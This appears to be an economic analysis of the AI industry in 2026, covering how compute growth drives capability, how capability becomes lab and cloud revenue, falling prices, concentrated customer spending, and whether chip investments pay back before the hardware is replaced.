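The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because models reach that standard later and more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays would be longer, and AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven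 years late instead of two.

The forecast assumes that experiment compute, rather than labour, limits algorithmic progress. In this model, adding a million AI researchers would make no difference unless they also had more compute for experiments. The model therefore excludes an acceleration driven by software alone by assumption, so its results are not evidence about whether one could happen. Including human researchers as an input changes the results only slightly: halving compute growth then cuts the growth of task length by about 45% instead of 50%.

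### How the forecast has held up

The predicted slowdown in compute has not arrived, so nobody can yet test whether it would delay progress, but the assumption of steady progress already looks doubtful. According to *METR Time Horizons*, task length doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

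OpenAI's compute growth did not speed up to match, so a given amount of compute growth now seems to go with more progress than before. Going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks takes between four and five doublings, which is about two and a half years at the older pace and about fifteen months at the newer one. At the newer pace, AI could reach one-month tasks before compute growth slows, and the predicted four-year delay would not apply to them. Longer tasks and higher reliability could still come years late.

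The faster pace may not last. Labs began by using little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total does. However, Epoch AI's analysis of several measures gives some reason to expect more than a brief jump. It found that reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, made an initial leap and also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

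### What a spending cut leaves in place

A company that stops buying chips still has its installed chips, its trained models and its researchers' knowledge, and it can go on improving those models. Capability would therefore keep rising in most downturns, though more slowly.

Suppose the industry tripled its compute to 100 units in a year, buying about 67 of them. The table shows what happens the following year if no chips drop out of use. The last column applies Whitfill and colleagues' rule, assuming that task length doubles every seven months when compute triples each year and that labs keep the same share of the industry's compute.

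| Purchases next year | Compute at the end of the year | Doubling time for task length |
|---|---|---|
| More than double, to 147 | 247 | 8.5 months |
| Stay at 67 | 167 | 15 months |
| Fall by half, to 33 | 133 | 27 months |
| Stop | 100 | no steady doubling |

Progress would slow sharply even if purchases only stayed level. The stock of compute would take more than twice as long to double, and the doubling time would lengthen again in later years because the same purchases would add a smaller percentage to a growing stock. A moderate downturn in spending would slow progress further, but the end of rapid growth would already have caused much of the slowdown.

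The rule is too pessimistic about what would happen if compute stopped growing. It gives the long-run growth rate, which is zero when compute is fixed. In practice, labs could keep finding better algorithms with the chips they had, though each improvement would take longer than the last.

Chips already on order would also keep arriving, so capabilities that were a year away might come almost on schedule. More distant capabilities would be delayed longer, because more of the progress towards them would depend on chips that nobody had ordered.

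Labs might not keep using the same share of compute for experiments, however. A lab short of cash could move chips from experiments to paying customers, which would slow research even while the industry's total compute was still growing. If customer demand also fell, chip rents would drop, and a lab with money left could afford more experiments than before.

### Losing compute that is already installed

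A war, a long power failure or a government order could take existing chips out of use. This would slow progress much more than a cut in purchases would. A lab that lost 90% of its compute would still have its best model, but it could do further training and run experiments at only a tenth of the previous rate.

Two simple ways of modelling such a cut are wrong. One divides all the compute the lab has ever used for training by ten, as if the lab had to start again with a smaller budget. The other leaves that total unchanged and multiplies it by the gain from each new improvement in algorithms, but a lab has to use new compute to benefit from a new method.

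A July 2026 analysis avoids both errors by applying each improvement only to training that comes after it. Progress falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better algorithms raise the value of the remaining compute. The lasting slowdown, *N*, follows from comparing the lab with an otherwise identical one that kept its chips, at the moment when each reaches the same capability. The smaller lab has a tenth of the compute and progresses 1/*N* times as fast, so its software must be 10/*N* times as efficient. More efficient software is harder to improve, which slows research further:

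*N* = *r* × (10 / *N*)^*β*

Here *r* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and *β* again measures how quickly improvements get harder. With the exponent of 0.45 that Tadepalli uses for research compute, a tenfold cut reduces research effort by a factor of 2.8. If *β* is 1, the lasting slowdown is about 5.3-fold. Simulations in the July analysis, which covered a range of assumptions, gave a median slowdown of about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

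That slowdown is relative to a lab whose compute stays fixed, as it roughly would if the industry stopped buying chips. If an advance would take two years with today's compute and no new chips, it would take about 12 years with a tenth of that compute, with an 80% interval of 7 to 16 years. If chip purchases instead fell by half, the advance would take less than two years, because the stock of compute would still be growing.

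The twelve-year figure assumes that nobody replaces the lost chips. In the example above, the industry was buying 67 units a year, so it could replace the 90 it lost in about sixteen months if the factories were intact and customers still had money. A conflict that also stopped chip production in Taiwan would delay AI for much longer than a temporary shutdown of data centres.

If a lab could no longer pay to rent its chips, its research would slow severely. But the chips would still work, and competitors could rent them, hire the lab's researchers and perhaps buy its models, so the field as a whole would lose much less time than the lab.

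Halting chip purchases and losing installed chips would differ most in their effects if AI could keep accelerating its own progress by improving software. A halt in purchases might then hardly delay progress, because AI systems doing research could keep improving algorithms on existing chips. Losing those chips would still slow them down, since they need compute both to run and to test their ideas.

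## How capability becomes revenue

A better model brings a lab more money only if customers find uses for it and pay enough for them. This is the least predictable step in the cycle, because it depends on how thousands of companies change the way they work.

### From a better model to a sale

Suppose an insurer's clerk takes 30 minutes to decide a claim. A model can draft the decision, but the clerk needs 10 minutes to check the draft and has to start again if it is wrong.

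| Share of drafts that are right | Average time per claim |
|---|---|
| No model | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 34 minutes |
| 50% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 13 minutes |

The model saves no time until it gets more than a third of its drafts right. Progress from 5% to 30% would raise its test scores without producing a sale, but a further rise to 50% could open a new market. Revenue can therefore stall or jump while capability rises steadily.

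Adoption of a useful model can still stall. An insurer, for example, has to connect the model to its records, satisfy lawyers and regulators, and retrain its clerks.

The lab's revenue then depends on how the insurer pays. If the insurer pays a fixed subscription, a clerk who uses the model ten times as much brings in no extra revenue but uses more of the lab's compute. If it pays by the token, its bill rises with use, but managers may limit use once they notice the bill. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate America as entering a "sticker shock" phase in June. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

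Competition limits what a lab can charge. If clerks cost $40 an hour, a model that gets 90% of drafts right saves the insurer about $11 a claim, and a lab without rivals could charge nearly that much. If several labs offer equally good drafts, the price falls towards the cost of running the model and the insurer keeps most of the saving.

Software development has passed through these steps fastest, partly because programmers can check much of a model's code by running it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, reached a critical threshold in late 2025 and drove the jump in revenue that followed.

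### How fast the labs' revenue is growing

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed sharply. The latest figures come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the first-quarter figure comes from *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (SaaStr, 2026), a software investor's blog post.

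| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Increase on the previous quarter | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | | |
| Second | $11.6bn | $6.8bn | 144% |
| Third | $17.0bn | $5.4bn | 47% |

Much of that 47% came from growth that had already happened by July. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July. If July's revenue was a twelfth of that, revenue grew only about 4% a month in August and September, compared with about 33% a month earlier in the year. At 4% a month, revenue would grow by about 60% in a year.

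OpenAI's revenue growth sped up over the same period. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI had released competitive new models and cut prices aggressively, so it may have taken some of the growth that Anthropic lost. Among American businesses that use Ramp, a payments company, the share paying OpenAI rose 1.1 percentage points in September, compared with about 0.3 points for Anthropic.

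Together the two labs earned about $27 billion, a little under 50% more than in the second quarter. At that pace, their revenue would multiply about 4.7 times in a year, matching the growth You and Bye estimate for 2025. Growth has therefore slowed to its 2025 pace after an exceptional first half, though Anthropic's monthly figures point to a further slowdown. The combined total is rough because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

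### Cloud growth and double counting

Cloud companies are also growing quickly. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), from the investment newsletter Second Order, compares their growth and signed orders. The newsletter's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) lists the minimum Anthropic must pay each company, whether or not it uses the capacity.

| July to September 2026 | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
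|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth over a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Signed orders | $578bn | $677bn (all of Microsoft's commercial business) | $561bn |
| Anthropic's minimum payments | $110bn | $45bn | $121bn |

AWS had revenue of $46.0 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, though Google's figure includes office software and sales of whole TPU systems. All three companies are still short of capacity, so their growth depends partly on how quickly they can open data centres.

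Adding cloud revenue to the labs' revenue counts some money twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about 58 cents for each dollar of sales. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 of it for compute. Together the two companies report $158 of revenue, but only $100 came from an end user. If Amazon then spends $30 of that $58 on Nvidia chips, the three companies report $188 of revenue, while end-user spending is still $100.

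Revenue-sharing deals make the revenue figures more confusing. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Synergy Research Group, which measures the cloud market, now ranks Anthropic among the ten largest providers. However, Anthropic rents much of its capacity from companies ranked above it.

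Some cloud revenue comes from investors' money rather than end users' payments. OpenAI's planned compute spending of $50 billion in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its record quarterly revenue of $10 billion. Investors have to cover the difference. If they stopped, cloud companies could lose sales even if no user cancelled a subscription.

The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimated that the whole generative AI industry had revenue of about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI this year, though the hardware will earn money for more than one year.

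Anthropic's spending explains only part of the growth in cloud revenue. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, so its quarterly bill has probably risen by around $7.5 billion in a year. Over the same period, the combined quarterly revenue of AWS and Google Cloud rose by about $28 billion. Even if Anthropic had spent the whole increase with those two companies, it would account for only about a quarter of their growth. The rest includes sales to other AI companies and to ordinary businesses.

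AI sales can also displace a company's older business. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and that investors fear AI is taking revenue from search. Search advertising helps pay for Alphabet's data centres, so the company could gain AI customers and still have less money to invest.

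### A few customers pay most of the bill

Among companies on Ramp, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. A typical firm in that top 1% spent $9,568 per employee on AI in September, about 600 times the median firm's $15.70. Ramp's customers include an unusually large number of start-ups and technology companies, so the pattern may not hold across the whole economy.

About 11,900 customers who each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue over the past year, according to company figures reported by the investor-data site Sacra. They paid an average of $2.2 million each, compared with about $230 for each of the other 40 million or so customers.

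A few budget decisions can therefore change the growth rate of the whole industry. The top 1% of firms on Ramp cut their spending per employee by 13% in August, and their September spending was still 3% below the July peak. Spending by the top 10% kept rising. The timing of the cut matches Anthropic's slowdown, but two months of data on a small group of firms can't establish a trend. If the cut lasted, new customers could not quickly make up for it, since it takes about 600 median firms to replace the spending of one top firm of the same size.

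Many of these customers could cut back quickly. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". But Anthropic's minimum payments to the cloud companies are fixed and equal about a fifth of the signed orders at both AWS and Google Cloud.

The neoclouds depend even more on single buyers. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that one customer provided 30% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter, and one provided 33% of Nebius's.

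### Why prices fall so fast

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research. They looked for the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

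Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a lab can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The rate depends heavily on the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

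Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by only about 30% a year. Most of the fall must come from more efficient models and software, and from lower profit margins.

Competition from open-weight models helps keep margins down. Anyone can download these models, so any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. A lab that stopped improving its model would soon face rivals selling an equally good one at close to the cost of running it. Even models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

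Economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this threat is smaller than it looks, because the frontier labs are also making any given level of performance cheaper to run (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). Sales figures partly support him. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But an open model can force a lab to cut its prices without winning many sales.

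### When lower prices bring in more revenue

Revenue is price multiplied by usage, so when the price falls, revenue rises only if usage grows by a larger factor. After a 13-fold fall in price, customers must use 13 times as much to keep revenue level. The table shows the effect on revenue at different elasticities, where elasticity is the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%.

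| Elasticity of usage | Usage after a 13-fold price fall | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8 times as much | down 40% |
| 1 | 13 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 22 times as much | up 67% |
| 1.43 | 39 times as much | tripled |

A price cut may not increase usage much if the model is only a small part of a job's cost. Suppose the insurer pays $1 a claim for a model that gets 90% of drafts right, while its clerks' remaining 13 minutes cost $8.67. If the model's price falls 13-fold, the total cost per claim falls by only about 10%. The lab's revenue per claim drops from $1 to 8 cents, and the insurer has no additional claims to make up the difference. Programmers, by contrast, can use more AI when it gets cheaper, for example by letting an agent try ten solutions instead of one.

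The average price that labs charge falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because many customers move to each new model instead of buying last year's capability at a discount. Labs' revenue therefore depends heavily on a steady supply of better models. But new models can also be cheaper to use. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5, according to SaaStr, so a customer would have to run about 67% more tasks for its bill to stay the same.

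Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the summer slowdown among the heaviest spenders mainly to falling prices. The Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn reports that, in Ramp's data, usage is growing fast while spending is flat at best (赵, *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*).

Anthropic's own price cuts appear to explain only part of the slowdown in its revenue growth. The company estimates that cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same usage at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. The estimate leaves out customers who switched to a cheaper model or to a rival, so falling prices across the market may have had a larger effect.

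The effect of falling prices on chip purchases depends on why prices fall. If a task becomes cheaper because it needs less compute, an AI lab can keep its profit margin but needs fewer chips for the same work. If competition forces the price down, the lab needs just as many chips and has less money to pay for them.

Anthropic's margin shrank in the third quarter. It earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, down from $2.08, according to Sacra. Since revenue rose by 47%, its compute bill must have risen by about 77%. Anthropic mainly blames expensive short-term rentals, so the chip shortage probably reduced its margin more than price competition did.

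### What customers get for their money

AI can now do much more paid work than it could a year ago. The Remote Labor Index tests how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a 2.5% success rate for the best agent. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

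If checking a project took a third as long as doing it, as in the insurer's case, only Fable 5.2 would save its user any time. Most projects would still need a person to redo them. Epoch AI likewise found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Studies of programmers show large gains in the amount of code they write and smaller gains in finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

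Researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Even when AI speeds up coding, someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find people who want the software.

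Any productivity gain across the economy is hard to detect. Economist Jason Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). According to Axios, a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies found that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI.

Most customers need only a small productivity gain to cover what they spend on AI. If an employee costs $15,000 a month, the median Ramp firm, which spends $15.70 per employee per month, breaks even with a gain of about 0.1%, too small to measure. A typical firm in the top 1% would need a gain of about 64%. A true doubling of output would justify that spending, but a 30% rise in releases would not.

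Some of the heaviest spenders on AI probably buy it to resell in their own products rather than to help their staff. A start-up that builds its product on Claude buys tokens as an input and needs only to resell them at a profit. Its spending depends on its customers' demand and may also rely on investors' money.

### Is adoption the bottleneck?

Goswami (2026) argues in *The AI Investment Cycle* that whether AI investment pays off will depend more on adoption than on capability, because organisations change "at human speed". He cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025. The typical Ramp firm's small bill suggests that this use can be very limited. On this view, a much better model would bring in little extra revenue at first, because most companies have not yet made full use of the current ones.

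The labs' growth is strong evidence that adoption can happen faster than Goswami's argument suggests. You and Bye point out that companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely more than double it in a year, whereas the two labs' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025. But so much of that revenue comes from a small group of heavy users that it could grow this fast even if adoption were slow almost everywhere else.

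You and Bye leave open how much of the growth comes from progress in the models and how much from wider adoption of existing ones. The answer affects how the investment loop would respond to a slowdown in AI progress. If adoption has been the limit, revenue could keep growing for years with today's models as more companies learn to use them, but buying more compute would do little to speed up that growth. If each new capability quickly creates its own market, as coding agents seem to have done, extra compute brings in more revenue, and the labs depend on finding the next such capability.

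Slow adopters would have to spend far more to sustain the recent pace of growth by themselves. If the top 1% of firms kept their spending level, all the other firms together would have to spend 11 times as much as they do now for total spending to triple in a year.

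## What the hardware must earn before it is replaced

AI revenue has to arrive quickly because a chip has only a few years to earn back its price before newer chips undercut it.

### Accounting life and useful life

Companies spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it, and record each year's portion as an expense called depreciation. A $30,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses if the company expects to use it for three years, and $5,000 a year if it expects to use it for six.

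A chip's accounting life is how long its owner expects to use it. Accountants also call this forecast its "useful life", but here that term means how long the chip is actually worth running, which becomes clear only later. A longer accounting life raises profit now and lowers it later, but it doesn't change the company's cash, because the chip has already been paid for. A shorter useful life costs the owner money, because the chip has fewer years in which to earn revenue.

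Railway tracks and fibre-optic cables can stay in use for decades. To repay $100 billion with a 10% yearly return, an asset has to bring in $10.6 billion a year after running costs if it lasts thirty years, but $26.4 billion if it lasts five. Fibre can also lie unused for years and still carry traffic when customers arrive, whereas a chip loses much of its value while idle.

### Repaying $100 billion

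Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings that last fifteen. Its cost of capital, the yearly return its lenders and shareholders require, is 10%. It keeps 60% of its revenue as cash after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

The cash an asset must bring in each year is

yearly cash = price × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

where *r* is the cost of capital and *n* is the asset's life in years. The formula is the same as for a mortgage with equal payments. For the chips, it gives 26.4% of the price, or $15.8 billion a year. For the buildings, it gives 13.1%, or $5.3 billion. The company therefore needs $21.1 billion of cash a year, and at a 60% margin that takes $35.1 billion of revenue.

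| Assumption changed | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $21.1bn | $35.1bn |
| Chips last three years | $29.4bn | $49.0bn |
| Chips last six years | $19.0bn | $31.7bn |
| Buildings last 25 years | $20.2bn | $33.7bn |
| Cost of capital is 16% | $25.5bn | $42.5bn |
| Cash margin is 80% | $21.1bn | $26.4bn |
| Chip earnings fall by a fifth each year | $27.9bn in the first year | $46.4bn in the first year |

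The life of the chips matters far more than that of the buildings. The last row may be the most realistic in normal times. If new chips offer 30% more performance per dollar each year, as they have historically, the price of a fixed amount of computing should fall by about 23% a year. The owner would then have to earn most of its money early.

The example leaves out taxes and resale value. It also assumes the company refills the buildings with new chips every five years, because an empty data centre would earn nothing in years six to fifteen.

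### Earning too little and failing to cover running costs

Utilisation is the share of capacity that customers pay for. Suppose the $35.1 billion depends on 80% utilisation, and the $14 billion of running costs stays the same however busy the chips are.

| Utilisation | Revenue | Cash after running costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $43.9bn | $29.9bn | Return above 10% |
| 80% | $35.1bn | $21.1bn | Return of exactly 10% |
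| 70% | $30.8bn | $16.7bn | Recovers the price, with a return below 10% |
| 50% | $22.0bn | $7.9bn | Never recovers the price |
| 30% | $13.2bn | −$0.9bn | Loses money by running |

At 70% and 50% utilisation, the hardware covers its running costs, but what is left does not repay the purchase price and the cost of capital within its useful life. The owner will regret the purchase and probably buy fewer chips next time. But it should keep the existing ones running, because shutting them down would give up $7.9 billion a year.

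At 30% utilisation, the owner would save money by switching the hardware off, although in practice the threshold could be somewhat lower because idle chips use less electricity. If returns fall short, owners order less new hardware. If revenue doesn't even cover running costs, they also take existing hardware out of use.

A company can report a profit despite a shortfall. At 70% utilisation, a company that had paid for the hardware with its own money would report an annual profit of $2 billion after deducting $14.7 billion in depreciation, but its shareholders could have earned more by investing elsewhere.

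The neocloud CoreWeave covers its running costs but not yet its cost of capital. It had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and paid $846 million in net interest, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Without the interest, it would have made a small profit. CoreWeave is growing fast and has to finance equipment before that equipment earns anything, so one quarter's loss does not prove that its chips will fail to pay off. But its financing has become expensive. Wheatley's *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (2026) reports that some of its bonds recently yielded more than 16%.

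### What the 2026 spending has to bring in

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will spend about $730 billion in 2026. Microsoft (2026) told investors that about two thirds of its capex in the second quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Alphabet's split is almost the same. Microsoft's share was about half in the third quarter of 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Assuming the same 10% cost of capital and 60% margin, the four companies' spending needs to bring in the following amounts.

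| Short-lived share | Life of short-lived assets | Cash needed a year | Revenue needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 years | $144bn | $240bn |
| Two thirds | 6 years | $144bn | $240bn |
| Two thirds | 5 years | $160bn | $267bn |
| Two thirds | 3 years | $228bn | $380bn |

This is the revenue needed to cover one year's purchases, in addition to the revenue needed to cover earlier ones. It overstates the revenue needed from AI alone, because the $730 billion includes Amazon's warehouses. Some of the return will come from extra advertising sales at Meta and Google instead of cloud revenue.

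End users would have to pay more than the cloud companies receive, because the labs in between have other costs. If all $267 billion came from labs with $1.72 in revenue for every dollar they spent on compute, as Anthropic had in the third quarter, their customers would have to pay about $460 billion a year.

The previous year's spending offers a rough check. *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026), an investor's map of the AI economy, estimates that the five hyperscalers spent about $431 billion in 2025. On the same assumptions, with two thirds in five-year assets, that spending needs $158 billion of revenue a year. The annualised revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud rose by about $157 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Some of that increase was ordinary cloud business, and some came from labs spending their investors' money, but it suggests that the 2025 purchases are earning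 roughly what they need to. The 2026 purchases need about 70% more revenue than the 2025 purchases.

The revenue required would keep rising with capex. A Goldman Sachs model cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) projects that AI capex will reach about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That year's purchases alone would need to bring in nearly $590 billion of revenue a year.

### Why published estimates disagree

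Newton concludes that AI infrastructure earns far too little. He starts with about $91 billion of yearly revenue at the frontier labs, assumes that 60% of it pays for computing, and adds a little direct spending by software companies, for a total of $54.9 billion. Dividing that by the $2.1 trillion invested in infrastructure from 2024 to 2026 gives a yield of 2.6%. If the assets last seven to ten years, they need a yield of 10% to 14% to cover depreciation. This implies that the labs' revenue would have to reach $350 billion to $500 billion a year before investors earned any return.

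The main weakness of this calculation is that it divides only the labs' payments by nearly everyone's hardware. If OpenAI and Anthropic account for 15% to 20% of the $2.1 trillion, in line with their share of the world's operating compute, their payments yield about 10% to 14% on that portion, which happens to match the range Newton says is needed. Meta's advertising chips and Microsoft's office assistants also earn money, though outsiders cannot see how much. Newton also notes that some of the 2026 investment is not yet in service.

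Other assumptions make his estimate too optimistic. He treats the labs' payments as pure return, without subtracting the cloud companies' electricity costs. He calls his own asset lives "very generous", since most of the money went into chips and memory. With a 10% cost of capital, the required yield would be 16% to 21%.

The labs have also grown since he wrote. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year, which would raise his 2.6% to about 3.6%.

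Carpinelli and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion by looking at a single rack of 72 Nvidia processors. Deploying the rack in January 2026 cost about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. Large cloud companies listed comparable racks at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, while running one cost about $0.2 million. A fully rented rack would therefore pay for itself in less than a year.

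But few large customers pay list prices. At the January low for Nvidia's similar B200 chip, about $4.30 an hour, 72 chips would bring in $2.7 million a year and take 1.8 years to repay the $4.5 million. At half utilisation, repayment would take almost four years of a five-year life. Neither estimate includes a return for investors.

Both estimates can be right about what they measure. A cloud company can recover its money quickly from a lab that pays high rents with investors' money, even if end users do not yet pay enough to cover those rents. Carpinelli and colleagues therefore show that renting out scarce chips is profitable now, which is weaker evidence that the whole investment will pay off.

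Short-lived equipment creates a lasting need for cash. If the roughly $490 billion of short-lived assets bought in 2026 lasts five years, replacing it at the same price would cost an average of $97 billion a year. Buying only enough new equipment to match its computing power could cost about a quarter as much if chips keep improving by 30% a year. But an owner that only maintained its computing power would fall behind competitors that were still expanding.

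### The dispute over accounting lives

Hyperscalers used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now mostly use five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Their recent changes to these periods have gone in different directions.

| Company | Assets | Accounting life | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Some servers and network equipment | 5 years | Cut from 6 years in early 2025 |
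| Meta | Most servers and network equipment | 5.5 years | Lengthened in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | Servers and network equipment | 2–6 years | Raised from 4 to 6 years in July 2022 |
| Microsoft | Data centres and offices | 25 years | Raised from 15 years in July 2026 |

The figures for Microsoft's servers come from Hudson Labs. Amazon attributed its cut to the faster pace of AI development and also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early.

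Microsoft now assumes its data center buildings will last longer, but this brings only "a minimal benefit" to its operating income, CFO Dive reports. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* explains that the change has a greater effect on reported capex because it moves future leases out of that figure. Microsoft therefore cut its capex forecast by $15 billion in July.

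In late 2025, Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the hyperscalers of depreciating their hardware over too many years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. If chips last only about three years, the understatement could be larger, because spending has risen so much since his estimate. For the four companies' 2026 purchases alone, cutting the assumed life of short-lived assets from 5.5 years to three would raise depreciation from about $88 billion a year to $162 billion.

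Cooper is not persuaded that the useful lives companies assume for their chips are unreasonable. Companies can sensibly replace the same chip at different times, and one that replaces its chips early can recover part of their cost by selling them. Managers also have a reason to be realistic, because assuming too long a life eventually leads to higher depreciation or an embarrassing charge like Amazon's.

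Cooper worries more about American accounting rules, which do not require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose a $100,000 server contains $60,000 of processors that last four years and $40,000 of other parts that last eight. Depreciating the parts separately gives an expense of $20,000 a year for the first four years. Depreciating the whole server over the parts' weighted average life of 5.6 years gives about $18,000 a year, so even an accurate average can make early profits look too high.

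Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the critics in November 2026 by arguing that software can keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft had given some evidence for this in July, when it told investors that it had quadrupled the work its systems do for its Copilot assistants since the start of the year, though newer chips may account for part of the gain. More efficient software also increases the supply of computing, which could push rents down.

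Rajgopal argues that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the investment in them earned enough. A company's accounts may not show a shortfall either. Under American rules, a company writes down equipment only if the total cash it expects from the equipment, without discounting for time, is less than the book value. If a company expects $60 billion of new chips to bring in $12.5 billion a year for five years, the total is $62.5 billion and it writes nothing down, even though the chips are worth only about $47 billion at a 10% cost of capital.

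### What old chips earned in 2026

Rental prices support the hyperscalers' case better than their critics expected. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so the oldest ones are four years old. By November 2026, renting one cost about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Silicon Data index quoted by Sing Tao Daily (2026). CoreWeave said prices for the H100 and the older A100 had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter.

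Measures of the H100's rental price differ. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put it at $2.74 an hour, while providers advertised a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices also move quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 on the computing marketplace Ornn in the month to early September.

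At $2.74 an hour and 80% utilisation, an H100 brings in about $19,000 a year. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate running costs that work out to about $2,800 a year for each of the newer, more powerful chips in their rack. If an H100 costs as much to run, its rent could fall by 85%, to about 40 cents an hour, before its owner should switch it off. A much smaller fall could ruin an owner who bought the chip recently.

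Scarcity most likely caused the increase. 정 reports that companies turned to the H100 when they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips. Newer chips have become more expensive too. The B200 reached $9.52 an hour in late November, as measured in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

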